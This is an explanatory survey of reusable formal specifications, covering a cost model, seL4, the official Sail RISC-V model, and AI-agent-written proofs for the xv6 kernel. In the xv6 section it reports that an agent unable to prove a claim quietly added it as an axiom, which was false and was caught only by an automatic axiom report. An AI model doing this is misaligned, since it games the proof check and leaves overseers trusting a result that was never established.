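# Reusable formal specifications: where one specification can serve many programs

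## What a specification costs and how reuse spreads the cost

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program or a machine must do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing checks only a finite number of inputs. For decades, formal verification was too laborious for all but a few systems because people had to write the proofs. AI systems now write many of them, so the work left for people is mostly writing the specification and making sure that it describes the right behavior. Some specifications apply to only one program, but others, such as the definition of a processor's instructions, can be written once and used for every program that runs on the processor.

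### A sorting function, specified and proved

A specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order needs two conditions. The first is that no number in the output is greater than the one after it. The second is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. A first attempt might include only the first condition, but then a function that always returns the empty list would meet the specification, and so would one that returns 1, 2, 3 whatever it receives.

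Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, a white paper on a computer science library, state both conditions for the merge sort algorithm. Without some bookkeeping, their theorem is:

for every list xs: IsSorted(mergeSort xs) ∧ Perm(mergeSort xs, xs)

The sign ∧ means "and". The two conditions on this line don't depend on how merge sort splits and merges its lists, so they would work for any other sorting routine. They form a small shared specification, which people write once and use for many programs or proofs. The conditions don't cover speed, so Barrett and colleagues bound the number of comparisons in a second theorem. They warn that the count relies on markers that the programmer places in the code by hand and could misplace.

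A proof is an argument that the statement holds for all lists. This one uses induction on the length of the list. A list with fewer than two elements is already in order. For a longer list, the proof assumes that the two halves come back correctly sorted, then shows that merging two sorted lists yields a sorted list with the same elements. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of such an argument and rejects it if any step does not follow. Examples are Lean, which CSLib uses, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The check is the same no matter who or what wrote the proof.

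If someone had defined IsSorted with the inequality the wrong way round, though, Lean would accept a proof about a function that sorts in descending order. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. In this example, it includes the definitions of IsSorted and Perm, the ordering on the numbers and Lean's own checker. If a conventional compiler turns the function into machine code, anyone relying on the running program also trusts the compiler and the processor. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) lists the trusted base for a collection of security software, which includes the match between each specification and the published standard, the unverified compiler, and the wrappers around network sockets and the source of random numbers.

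### Three costs, and what seL4 paid

Verification has three costs: someone writes the specification, someone checks that it matches what people want, and someone proves that the code meets it.

Checking that a specification captures what the user wants is easy to overlook. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls it the central bottleneck, because only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Asked to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a programmer may return 1, 2, 3, 4 or may drop every 2 and return 1, 3, 4. A valid specification can be written for either reading. In another of Lahiri's examples, a model wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and none to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but an empty list always satisfies it. An automated check found the flaw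 by changing the expected outputs of test cases and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

The standard example of the third cost is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports 2.2 person-years for designing and coding the kernel and 20.5 for proving it correct. About 9 of those 20.5 went into general tools and proof libraries and 11 into the proofs about seL4 itself. The abstract specification, which describes what each kernel call must do, took four person-months, less than 2 percent of the total. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the effort per line of C as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work.

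Four person-months probably understates the effort that went into the specification. The first stage of the proof required some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one beneath it, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. The team was still working out what the kernel should do during the proof, and that work was counted as proof effort.

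### What AI-written proofs leave to people

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, which suits language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how a model proposes candidate proofs and a conventional checker rejects the faulty ones, so a hallucination can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. The checker does not catch mistakes in the theorem's statement or in the definitions behind it.

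Model use for writing proofs is already cheap. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) records two machine-written proof developments of about 2,000 lines each. Each cost roughly $140 in model use, or about seven cents a line. At that rate, a proof as long as seL4's 200,000 lines would cost around $14,000 in model use. Kernel proofs may well be harder per line, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The human reviewers of the two developments did not need to check the proofs, so they spent their effort checking whether the theorem statements and definitions matched the paper that the agents were formalising.

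Philipp's agents needed about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros for three modules: two encryption schemes and a prototype of the remote-login protocol SSH. They proved the absence of run-time errors, which is a generic property, meaning one that can be stated without knowing a program's purpose. In the SSH code, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the formula, and the fault came to light when the first encrypted packet failed against another SSH program. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that generative AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust.

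Models can write specifications too, but with much less success. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from software projects. The model resolved 85 percent unaided and 95 percent when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself and verify its code against it, it did no better than unaided, and only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones constrained only part of the required behaviour. AI agents had also written the correct specifications, but with access to the accepted fix and the tests. Those agents could evidently use the formal language, whereas the tested model lacked information about what the developers wanted. For new software, people have to supply that information.

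Researchers disagree about how much work the remaining task, writing specifications, will take. Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and expects AI to help by translating between formal and natural language. Donaldson, who has worked in the field since 2003, finds specifications harder to write than the field's advocates have claimed. In *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues concede that little is understood about what makes a specification correct, and list the reuse of specifications among the open questions.

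### A cost model

Suppose that n programs need specifications, and count only human work on writing and checking them, in person-months. If each program gets its own specification at cost s, the total is

n·s.

Now suppose that part of the matter is common to all of them. Someone writes and checks a shared specification once, at cost S. Each program then needs a further a to fit the shared specification to it, and b for its program-specific specification, the part that holds for that program alone. With sorting, fitting means stating which order applies: by date, say, or by surname. If the program is a payroll system, b covers the pay rules. The total is

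S + n(a + b).

Sharing is cheaper when S + n(a + b) < n·s. Moving the terms in n to one side gives n(s − a − b) > S. As long as s is larger than a + b, the two totals are equal at

n = S / (s − a − b),

the break-even number. If a + b is as large as s, no number of programs will pay back the shared specification.

If S = 60, s = 12, a = 1 and b = 3 (figures invented for illustration), each program saves 12 − 1 − 3 = 8 person-months, and the break-even number is 60/8 = 7.5. Seven programs are too few to break even, and eight give a small gain.

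| Programs | Separate specifications | Shared specification | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 76 | −28 |
| 8 | 96 | 92 | 4 (4%) |
| 20 | 240 | 140 | 100 (42%) |
| 100 | 1,200 | 460 | 740 (62%) |

The percentage saving levels off as more programs share the specification. Dividing the saving by n·s gives (s − a − b)/s − S/(n·s). The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the percentage can never exceed (s − a − b)/s, which is two thirds with these figures. Doubling S to 120 moves the break-even number to 15 but leaves the ceiling unchanged, whereas raising b from 3 to 9 moves break-even to 30 programs and lowers the ceiling to one sixth. Adding programs can therefore offset a large S, but it cannot raise the low ceiling that results when the programs have little in common.

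These formulas leave out proofs. Suppose each program also needs p person-months of human proof work, whether or not it shares a specification. The ceiling becomes (s − a − b)/(s + p), which is 8/132, or 6 percent, when p = 120. For seL4, even an abstract specification that took no work to write would have saved only about 3 percent of the work specific to that kernel. The question has become more pressing because, as machines take over the proofs and p falls towards zero, the ceiling rises back towards two thirds.

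The model is also crude because it leaves out differences between programs, the upkeep of the shared specification, and the possibility that the first version is wrong.

### Reusing specifications and reusing proofs

Projects have long reused proofs as well. Klein et al. needed 20 person-years of proof effort for the seL4 kernel, and expected that a team repeating the work on a new kernel with the same methods would need 6. They also reused a proof within seL4. To show that no program can modify data without authorisation, they proved the property only for the abstract specification, which took 7.4 person-months. The property also holds for the C code because an existing proof shows that the code refines the specification, meaning that the code does only what the specification allows. They estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken about ten times as long.

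These savings were in human labour, because people wrote the proofs. When a machine writes them, reusing a proof mostly saves machine time. If the proof were lost, an agent could search for another, which the checker would accept by the same rules. Proofs can even move between proof assistants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) mention in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they have ported their entire 1.6-million-line proof of the xv6 kernel from Rocq to Lean.

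If a specification is lost, an agent could write a new one, but a person would have to check again that it means the right thing, and the proof assistant can't help with that. Reusing a specification therefore saves human judgement, which is scarcer than machine time. Reusing a proof mainly saves machine time, which still costs money. It can also save some human judgement, because a large proof contains human decisions about how to divide the problem into layers, which a later project can borrow. A library routine that comes with both its specification and its proof, as planned for CSLib, saves some of both.

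### The "big specification" proposal

In *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, Broy, Ruess and Shankar (2025) propose a deliberate, shared effort to write a core set of 8 to 10 "big specifications" for the components on which most other software depends. Engineers should be able to combine these specifications. The candidates include instruction sets (the machine instructions a processor accepts, and their effects), separation kernels, cryptographic libraries, real-time operating systems, databases and compilers. The article lists the formalisations of WebAssembly (a portable format for compiled code), the RISC-V instruction set and seL4 as efforts already under way.

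They estimate, from experience with large verification projects, that the whole set would take 100 to 120 person-years. The article doesn't break this figure down by component. If the estimate is right, each specification takes 10 to 15 person-years, or 120 to 180 person-months. With the invented values of s, a and b from above, such a specification would break even at 15 to 23 programs, which is few for a processor or a widely used cryptographic library.

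It is also at least thirty times what seL4's abstract specification required. The seL4 team was specifying a small kernel while designing it. A specification of an existing instruction set or database has to fit products and documents that many parties already depend on, and Broy and colleagues describe the work as largely a social process among people with different interests. They also accept that even the most precise specification only approximates the real system, so verified software can still contain alarming bugs.

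The name comes from a programme at the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematical research institute in Cambridge. *Workshop on "Big Specification"* (Sewell, 2024) announced the programme's workshop for 7 to 11 October 2024, organised by Philippa Gardner, Neel Krishnaswami, Natarajan Shankar and Sewell. The tentative schedule that the forum user bacam posted for the Rocq community opens with three talks on processors, followed by one on verifying a hypervisor, the software that runs several operating systems on one machine. According to Broy and colleagues, the meeting confirmed that there are not yet enough big specifications that engineers could combine into real applications. Shankar co-wrote that article and co-organised the meeting, so the two are not independent sources.

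Someone also has to pay S before the first program benefits, and a company with only one program to verify has little reason to do so. The Isaac Newton Institute programme scheduled two hours for this problem on 15 October, in a *Discussion* (2024) of adoption, organisation and funding.

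## The official RISC-V instruction set model

Instruction sets are one candidate for big specifications, and the case for sharing them is easy to make. An instruction set defines what each machine instruction does to memory and to the registers, the processor's small storage cells. Every program that runs on a processor becomes a sequence of these instructions, whatever language it was written in, so n in the cost model is the number of programs for that processor. Chip makers often keep the same instruction set in new designs so that existing software will run on them. The manual is usually public, since compiler writers and chip designers both work from it.

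RISC-V is an open instruction set that companies and universities develop through an association, RISC-V International (formerly the RISC-V Foundation). After a public review in 2019, the association adopted an official formal specification written in a language called Sail.

### One partial model per project

Before that, people who wanted to prove things about machine code had little to start from except manuals. Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019), in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, count 6,300 pages in the manual for ARMv8-A, the instruction set of almost all mobile devices, and 4,700 in Intel's. The manuals are prose and pseudocode, which nobody can run or use directly in a proof, so verification projects wrote their own formal models, usually of just the instructions they needed.

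*Sail, RISC-V, and CHERI-RISC-V* (Mundkur, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) lists several of these models. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has models of PowerPC, Arm, x86 and RISC-V in Rocq. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, has models of five instruction sets in another proof assistant, HOL4. The seL4 project had an Arm model in Isabelle. Three teams had thus described versions of Arm in three proof assistants. Few of the models covered virtual memory, interrupts and the other features that an operating system relies on. Armstrong and colleagues add that none was linked to a manufacturer's own reference model, and that with so many models it is hard to justify the effort of checking any one of them.

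### How Sail describes an instruction

Sail resembles the pseudocode in manufacturers' manuals, so hardware engineers can read it. The definition of an instruction has one part for its encoding, the pattern of bits that represents it in memory, and another for its effect. The RISC-V instruction ADDI adds a constant to a register. Without some notation, its encoding is

imm @ rs1 @ 000 @ rd @ 0010011

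where @ joins strings of bits. The constant, imm, takes 12 bits. The numbers of the source register rs1 and the destination register rd take 5 each, and the fixed patterns 000 and 0010011 identify the instruction as ADDI. That makes 12 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 32 bits. The instruction to add 10 to register 6 and put the sum in register 5 is 000000001010 00110 000 00101 0010011. The Sail tool uses the same line in both directions, to encode instructions and to decode them.

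The effect is

X(rd) = X(rs1) + sign_extend(imm)

where X(rs1) is the content of the source register. The function sign_extend widens the constant from 12 bits to the 32 or 64 bits of a register by copying its top bit, which keeps negative numbers negative.

In Sail the length of a bit string is part of its type. The type checker, which examines the definitions before anyone runs them, therefore rejects a definition that adds a 12-bit constant to a 64-bit register without widening it, or an encoding whose fields add up to 31 bits. Some lengths depend on other values. One Arm function builds the floating-point number 3.0 in 16, 32 or 64 bits. If the whole number has N bits and its exponent has E (5, 8 or 11), the fraction gets N − (E + 1). The checker has to show that sign, exponent and fraction fill the number exactly:

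1 + E + (N − (E + 1)) = N.

The checker passes questions about bounds to Z3, an automatic solver. Armstrong and colleagues report that, in the Arm specification, the checker settled 2,695 such questions and left 48 unsolved.

An instruction definition can have the right field widths and still be wrong. For example, if an author swapped rs1 and rd in the encoding, the definition would still pass the type checker because both fields are 5 bits wide.

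### Signed division

Division needs more decisions than addition, because a divisor can be zero. The RISC-V instruction DIV divides one signed number by another and rounds towards zero, and REM gives the remainder. For 32-bit numbers, typical results are:

| Case | Dividend | Divisor | DIV | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Division by zero | 7 | 0 | −1 | 7 |
| Overflow | −2,147,483,648 | −1 | −2,147,483,648 | 0 |

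RISC-V International's *RISC-V Unprivileged ISA* (2019) states the special cases of division for any width L. Signed division overflows only when the dividend is −2^(L−1), the smallest signed number, and the divisor is −1, because the true quotient, 2^(L−1), is one more than the largest signed number.

Division by zero returns a value in RISC-V, whereas on many processors it causes a trap, which interrupts the program and hands control to other software. RISC-V International's *"M" Extension for Integer Multiplication and Division, Version 2.0* gives two reasons for this choice. The trap would have been the only arithmetic trap in the standard instruction set, and a compiler for a language that requires an exception needs to add only one branch instruction to each division. The returned quotient is a row of ones in binary, which represents −1 as a signed number and the largest possible unsigned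 number, and is the natural output of a simple divider circuit.

The Sail code, which RISC-V International's *div* (2024) shows in full, first checks that the processor has the multiplication and division extension, since small processors may omit it. It then converts both register values to mathematical integers, which have no size limit, and goes through these steps:

1. If the divisor is 0, let q be −1. Otherwise let q be the quotient, rounded towards zero.
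2. If the division is signed and q is larger than the largest signed number, replace q with the smallest signed number.
3. Convert q back to bits and store it in rd.

For −2,147,483,648 divided by −1, step 1 gives 2,147,483,648. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, so step 2 replaces q with −2,147,483,648, as the manual requires. The same code also handles unsigned division, using a flag that changes how it reads the registers.

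Alongside the Sail code, the page defines the instruction in a second language, IDL. The IDL version tests for both special cases before dividing. RISC-V International therefore has two machine-readable descriptions of the same instruction, and someone has to make sure they agree.

### One source for the emulator, the manual and the proofs

The Sail tool generates a C++ program from the Sail source, which engineers can build into an emulator that runs RISC-V programs on an ordinary computer. According to RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, the emulator can start Linux, FreeBSD and seL4. It also records which branches of the specification a set of tests has exercised, so engineers can see what they have not yet tested. The Sail tool also produces fragments of documentation for manuals. A companion program, Isla, works through the definitions symbolically to generate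 test sequences that reach many of their branches. A version for checking hardware designs is in progress.

For proofs, the Sail tool generates definitions in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. REMS, the Cambridge and Edinburgh research project behind Sail, added Lean support most recently, in version 0.19, and called its first version highly experimental. Sail instructions change registers in place, but proof assistants work with mathematical functions, so the tool turns each instruction into a function that takes the machine's state and returns a new one. Isabelle's types cannot express a calculated length such as N − (E + 1), so for Isabelle the tool splits the definition into cases for 16, 32 and 64 bits.

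When engineers find a mistake by running the emulator, they correct it in the Sail source, and the definitions then generated for all three proof assistants include the correction. This works only if the translations are faithful, which the developers have tested but not proved. In one test, Mundkur and colleagues turned the Isabelle definitions of a research processor, CHERI-MIPS, back into a program. It ran the processor's test suite successfully but slowly.

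### Choosing and maintaining the RISC-V model

RISC-V had several competing formal models. Nikhil's *ISA Formal Spec Update* (2018) described a plan to publish, within a couple of months, a formal specification based on one of them. A year later, the association's technical group, which Nikhil chaired, put five candidates to public review from 29 March to 13 May 2019. RISC-V International's *ISA Formal Spec Public Review* lists them as GRIFT from the company Galois, Forvis from Bluespec, Kami from SiFive, riscv-plv from MIT, and the Sail model from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Each team had developed its model for its own purposes. In *Invititation to provide feedback on RISC-V ISA Formal Specs*, Nikhil told prospective reviewers that most of the models could already boot Linux.

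The group wanted a specification that tools could process and that engineers without training in formal methods could read. The association selected the Sail model. Its emulator booted Linux in about 4 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for Forvis. Unlike Forvis and GRIFT, the Sail model was also already linked to RISC-V's rules for memory shared between cores.

In 2019 the model had about 5,000 lines. It has since grown to cover floating-point, vector, cryptographic and bit-manipulation instructions, in addition to the 32-bit and 64-bit base sets, three privilege levels and virtual memory. The standard leaves some choices to chip makers, such as whether a load from a misaligned address causes a trap, and users of the model set these in a configuration file. Setting them takes little work, which the cost model counts as part of *a*, the work of fitting the shared specification to one case.

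S, by contrast, grows over time, because RISC-V keeps adding instructions, though the old ones don't change. According to the minutes of RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025), contributors added 17 extensions that year and cut the backlog of proposed changes from 57 to 27. Volunteers and paid staff, including a contractor hired that year, shared the work. The model still needed about 1.1 person-years of work to cover the mandatory parts of RVA23, a standard bundle of extensions, with the main gaps in debugging and hypervisor support. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* records nine more ratified extensions in version 0.10, in February 2026, and Mundkur (2026), in *Prepare release 0.11*, prepared the next version in April.

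Attendees at the same meeting discussed what the reference model should become. Derek Hower of Qualcomm wanted to generate the human-readable manual from it, so that there would be fewer specifications to keep consistent. Krste Asanović of SiFive asked for complete proposals, in which Sail could be one component.

### Tests against other simulators

The model's developers test it with the standard RISC-V test suite and can also run suites for the vector instructions. They have also run random instructions on both the Sail emulator and Spike, an older simulator that engineers have long treated as the reference, and compared the results after each instruction. While writing the model, Armstrong and colleagues found bugs in Spike and ambiguities in how the manual describes interrupts.

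The vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, are harder to get right because their behavior depends on settings that a program can change as it runs. *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector* (Schlägl, Ruep and Große, 2026) compared the two simulators on these instructions. The results differed in 194 of 85,338 tests with valid instructions (0.23 percent) and in 2,868 of 76,955 tests that included invalid ones (3.73 percent). In 1,803 of the 2,868 cases, the Sail emulator executed an instruction that Spike rejected. In another 1,038, it stopped with an internal error when it should have raised a trap.

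A disagreement between simulators does not by itself show which one is wrong. Some disagreements came from adding floating-point numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Schlägl and colleagues confirmed two bugs in the official model after consulting the manual and the Sail code. The model rejected some valid uses of one instruction and failed to set a flag after certain subtractions. A proof about software that uses these instructions would have relied on the wrong behavior.

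### Arm's specification in Sail

Arm had already written most of what a formal model needs, in a pseudocode called ASL that its manuals had long used. Alastair Reid led an effort at Arm to turn ASL into a language that machines can check and execute. Arm published large parts of the resulting specification in 2017, but without tools for running it or proving properties of it.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote a program that translates ASL into Sail. The public specification was about 23,000 lines, more than four times the size of the RISC-V model at the time. They had to change by hand 525 of the about 30,000 lines in a fuller version that Arm had not published. They tested that version against Arm's internal validation suite and booted Linux on it. The Sail project now offers complete translations of later versions, up to Armv9.4-A, under an open licence that Arm agreed to.

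Arm had therefore done much of the work counted in S for its own purposes before the researchers arrived. The translation also starts from the text behind Arm's reference manual, so it has an authority that a model by outsiders would lack. The RISC-V model had to be written by hand, and it became authoritative because the association chose it. But its writers could influence a standard that was still changing, and they did not have to wait for a company to release anything.

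### Shared memory, devices and timing

The Sail model describes instructions one at a time on a single core. On real processors with several cores, memory accesses can take effect out of order. For example, two cores may each write to one location and then read the other's, and both may read the old value. This could not happen if the two programs' instructions ran one at a time in some interleaved order. A separate memory model defines the ordering rules, and researchers have connected the Sail definitions to it for ordinary programs. They also wrote about 7,000 litmus tests, which are tiny programs whose possible outcomes depend on those rules. On a SiFive chip, they observed only outcomes that an interleaving could explain, so those runs gave no evidence about the weaker orderings that the standard permits. The ordering rules for virtual memory and interrupts were still an open research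 problem when Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2019. As of February 2026, the emulator still had no multicore simulation.

Devices such as timers, network cards and terminals are mostly outside the instruction set too. The emulator includes a few simple ones so that operating systems can boot, but anyone verifying a driver has to find or write a specification of the device.

The model also does not describe how long an instruction takes. The RISC-V extension Zkt guarantees that certain instructions take the same time regardless of the data they process, so that an attacker cannot infer a secret key from the timing. RISC-V International lists Zkt as supported and notes that it has no impact on the model. A proof over this model therefore cannot rule out a timing leak in an encryption routine, even though it can show that the routine computes the right output.

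### A second model in Rocq

Some projects have kept using other models since the official one appeared. In the forum thread *Are you collaborating with RISC-V on the formal ISA spec?*, seL4 developers say that their proofs about compiled RISC-V code use a model in an older language, L3. The project began long before the official specification existed, and its tools connect to L3. They say the available models differ mainly in completeness and tools, and much less in what the instructions mean.

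Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, wrote a new model for other reasons. They wanted to connect RISC-V to existing formal definitions of compilers and hardware in Rocq, but found the definitions generated from Sail hard to combine with these. They also objected that no one has verified the translation from Sail to Rocq, so the translation is part of the trusted base of every proof that uses it. The generated definitions also came without proofs that individual instructions have the expected properties.

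An interaction tree represents a program by its exchanges with its surroundings. Each exchange is an event, such as reading a register or writing to memory, and the tree has a continuation for every possible reply. Two programs in different languages are equivalent if their events match and, after matching replies, their later events and final results match too. One program may take more internal steps than the other and still be equivalent.

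Kan and Ertel used the model in three case studies:

- *Compiled code.* They took an array lookup, base[idx] in C, in the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler and in RISC-V code. The RISC-V version multiplies the index by four, adds the start address and loads the value. They proved that both versions load from the same address and end with the same value, provided that the address calculation does not overflow and the memory access succeeds.
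- *Reordering.* Some processors can fuse two adjacent instructions into one operation, so a compiler may move instructions to bring such pairs together. In a sequence of five instructions with two pairs, joining both would leave three operations. It would also move an instruction that uses its own position in memory to calculate a jump target, and the program would jump to the wrong place. Kan and Ertel proved that joining only the other pair, which leaves four operations, preserves the result for all values of the constants.
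- *Hardware.* They proved that an arithmetic circuit in the hardware language Kôika returns the value that the model requires for all ten basic operations on two integer registers, such as addition and subtraction.

These proofs show that one model can connect to software above it and hardware below it. So far they cover only one array lookup, one reordering and one circuit. They do not yet include a verified compiler or a complete processor.

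The new model covers much less of RISC-V than the official one and omits, for example, the vector instructions. Kan and Ertel proved 131 lemmas about the effects of instructions, and their model passed all 3,228 official test cases for the extensions it covers. The tests caught mistakes that the lemmas had missed. One instruction reads a control register and normally writes a value back, but the manual forbids the write when the source is register 0, which always contains zero. The first version of the model performed the write anyway, which caused an error on a read-only register. The lemmas could not reveal this mistake because they were based on the same misreading of the manual as the definitions, and Kan and Ertel had to correct both.

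Writing the model directly in Rocq removes the Sail translator from the trusted base, but it adds the assumption that Kan and Ertel transcribed the standard correctly. They followed the Sail model closely, partly to make it easier to prove later that the two models agree. A proof in Rocq would still involve the translator, because it would compare their definitions with the ones generated from Sail. It would still be useful, because a translation error could then survive only if the handwritten model contained the same mistake.

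## A kernel and a JavaScript engine proved against the same processor model

Kan and Ertel wrote their own processor model and tried it on small examples. Two other 2026 projects built much larger proofs on the official Sail model. At MIT, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved what the operating system xv6 can print after a user types certain commands. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) proves that a small JavaScript engine never crashes. AI agents wrote nearly all the proofs in both projects. People chose the theorems, and in the xv6 project they also designed much of the argument.

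### From the kernel's bytes to the console

xv6 is a small Unix-like system for teaching, with processes, pipes and a file system, and it runs on several cores at once. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The theorem concerns the serial console, the text terminal from which a user operates the machine. If the user types "echo hello world", the machine may print its start-up message, the shell's prompt and then "hello world", or one of certain permitted errors, for example when memory has run out. It may print nothing else. The theorem also covers cat, grep and a few other commands, alone or joined by pipes, and files that survive a restart.

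This is a safety property, so it restricts the output but does not require any. A machine that printed nothing would satisfy it, so the authors point to a run on the QEMU emulator in which xv6 does print the text. The theorem also does not rule out one process learning another's data. If the user overwrites the shell with "echo xx > /sh", the theorem stops restricting the output, although the kernel's own data stay intact.

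The proof starts from two files that the ordinary build produces, the compiled kernel and the initial contents of the disk. Scripts copy their bytes into Rocq. Because the theorem is about these bytes, nobody has to trust the C compiler. In one place the source code divides the distance between two addresses by 360, the size of a table entry. The compiler avoids the slow division. It shifts the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a number M chosen so that

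45 · M = 1 (mod 2^64).

The distance is always a multiple of 360, say 360k, so the shift gives 45k and the multiplication gives k. The processor executes this trick instead of the division in the source, so the agents had to prove the trick correct.

The Sail model defines what one core does with the bytes. In each cycle the core checks for interrupts, fetches an instruction, decodes it and executes it, translating addresses through page tables along the way. Every access to memory becomes an event, and the model leaves open what memory replies. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the rest of the machine:

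- *Shared memory.* A log holds every write in order, and each core has a position in the log. A read returns the latest value of its address as of that position or any later one, so a core may see an old value for a while. An atomic instruction moves the core to the end of the log.
- *Devices.* There are two serial ports, an interrupt controller, and a disk controller that copies data to and from memory while the cores run.
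- *Power failure.* Power may fail between any two steps, even in the middle of an instruction. At the next start, memory holds a fresh copy of the kernel, and the disk holds whatever had reached it.

Eight cores and several devices can take their steps in far too many orders for a proof to go through one by one. The authors' framework, MachCSL, therefore uses concurrent separation logic, in which a proof about a piece of code lists the registers and memory locations that the code owns. No other core or device may touch these in the meantime. Suppose a function takes a lock, adds 1 to a shared counter and releases the lock. At every moment, the following holds:

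(lock = 0 and the lock owns the counter) or lock = 1.

To take the lock, a core writes 1 into it and reads the old value in a single indivisible instruction. If the old value was 0, the core has exclusive access to the counter. If it was 1, another core has the lock, and this one tries again. The compiler may turn the addition into a load, an add and a store, but the proof can treat these three instructions as if no other core existed.

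Function specifications are unusual here because a processor never finishes. Each is roughly the claim that if the machine can safely continue from the return address, it can safely start at the function's first instruction. The agents proved such claims for the kernel's functions and then for the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the kernel.

The last stage covers the programs. A program called init starts the shell, which makes a copy of itself, and the copy turns into echo, which writes to the console. In the proof, the right to use the console passes down this chain and returns when echo exits. An invariant requires the bytes printed so far to be a permitted response to the input so far, and the proof of each program shows that its next write preserves the invariant. An adequacy theorem then translates the result into a statement about machine executions and console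 bytes that doesn't mention ownership.

### The ready-made part and the written parts

The statement of the theorem depends on only a small share of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq:

| Definitions behind the statement | Lines | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Sail RISC-V model, translated to Rocq | 21,212 | Ready-made |
| Machine and shared memory | 1,202 | Written |
| Serial ports, interrupt controller, disk | 1,797 | Written |
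| Initial disk image, apart from its bytes | 37 | Written |
| Permitted console output | 1,591 | Written |

The processor model makes up 82 percent of these lines. That figure somewhat overstates its share of the work, because a program generated the Rocq text from the Sail source. Still, writing a comparable processor model would have been a project in itself, and this one only had to be configured. The models of memory and devices, another 12 percent, describe a machine and not xv6, so someone verifying a different kernel for the same machine could reuse them. Only the permitted console output, about 6 percent, describes what the programs should do. In the cost model, it is most of *b*, the program-specific specification.

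All of these definitions belong to the trusted base. If the disk model kept data that a real disk would lose in a power failure, Rocq would still accept the proof. The trusted base also includes the translator from Sail to Rocq, Rocq's proof checker, the script that copies the kernel's bytes, and the command that lists the axioms behind the theorem.

The specifications of individual kernel functions, including the system calls, take up 85,030 lines, but hardly any of that has to be trusted, because these specifications are steps in the proof. If a specification is false, the agents cannot prove it, and if it is too weak, the proofs of the functions that rely on it fail. The same is true of 145,938 lines of kernel abstractions and invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore read this material less carefully than the final statement.

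The work still took the authors a good deal of thought. Without guidance, the agents specified the file system in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, and the specifications grew until the proofs stalled. The authors made them introduce files, directories and inodes (the records that describe files), and the agents then finished. Over the 102 days, the two authors typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in total, or roughly three times the length of their paper. The subscriptions for the agents cost less than $3,000.

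The kernel theorem takes the application as a parameter, so the system-call specifications can also be used to prove properties of new programs without changing the kernel proof. For each new set of programs, an author supplies an invariant that holds for the initial disk and after every restart, proofs of the programs against the system-call specifications, and a proof that the invariant implies the desired behaviour. For the existing commands, the invariant and proofs took 263,801 lines, about a fifth of everything the agents wrote. A later project could reuse another fifth, 265,349 lines, which concerns RISC-V machines and programs in general.

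Two incidents show what people still had to check. An agent could not prove a claim about how xv6 allocates inodes, so it added the claim as an axiom. An automatic report of all axioms exposed the addition, and the claim turned out to be false because the kernel had a bug. Later, the authors asked an agent to archive the finished parts of the project and learned that crash safety was not finished. The theorem at that stage assumed that each restart began with a fresh disk image, so it did not show that the file system could recover from a crash. A bullet point in a long design document had recorded the problem, but the authors had not read that far.

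Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked the machine model by running 77 small tests on QEMU and, where the hardware allowed, on a StarFive board and a simulated open-source processor. They found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the disk model completed requests in order, but QEMU can reorder them, so they had to correct the model and revise the proof of the disk driver. The first memory model made every write visible to all cores at once, which QEMU does not do. The current model is weaker but still stricter than the RISC-V standard requires, so the theorem does not cover every chip that conforms to the standard.

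One discrepancy came from the ready-made part. Processors keep recent address translations in a small cache, and the Sail model fixes both the cache's size, at 64 entries, and the rule for which entry a new one replaces. In one test, QEMU kept a translation that the model would have discarded. An emulator needs a definite rule, but a proof should hold for every cache that a manufacturer might build. The discrepancy was left unresolved.

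### Eleven bugs in xv6

The project uncovered ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in its grep program. Some turned up during failed proof attempts and others while specifications were being written. When a program asked the kernel to kill process 0, for example, the kernel marked an unused slot in its process table, and whichever process later took that slot died at once. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but it made the system call's specification look odd. The grep program stopped reading at any line of 1,023 bytes or more and silently ignored the rest of the file.

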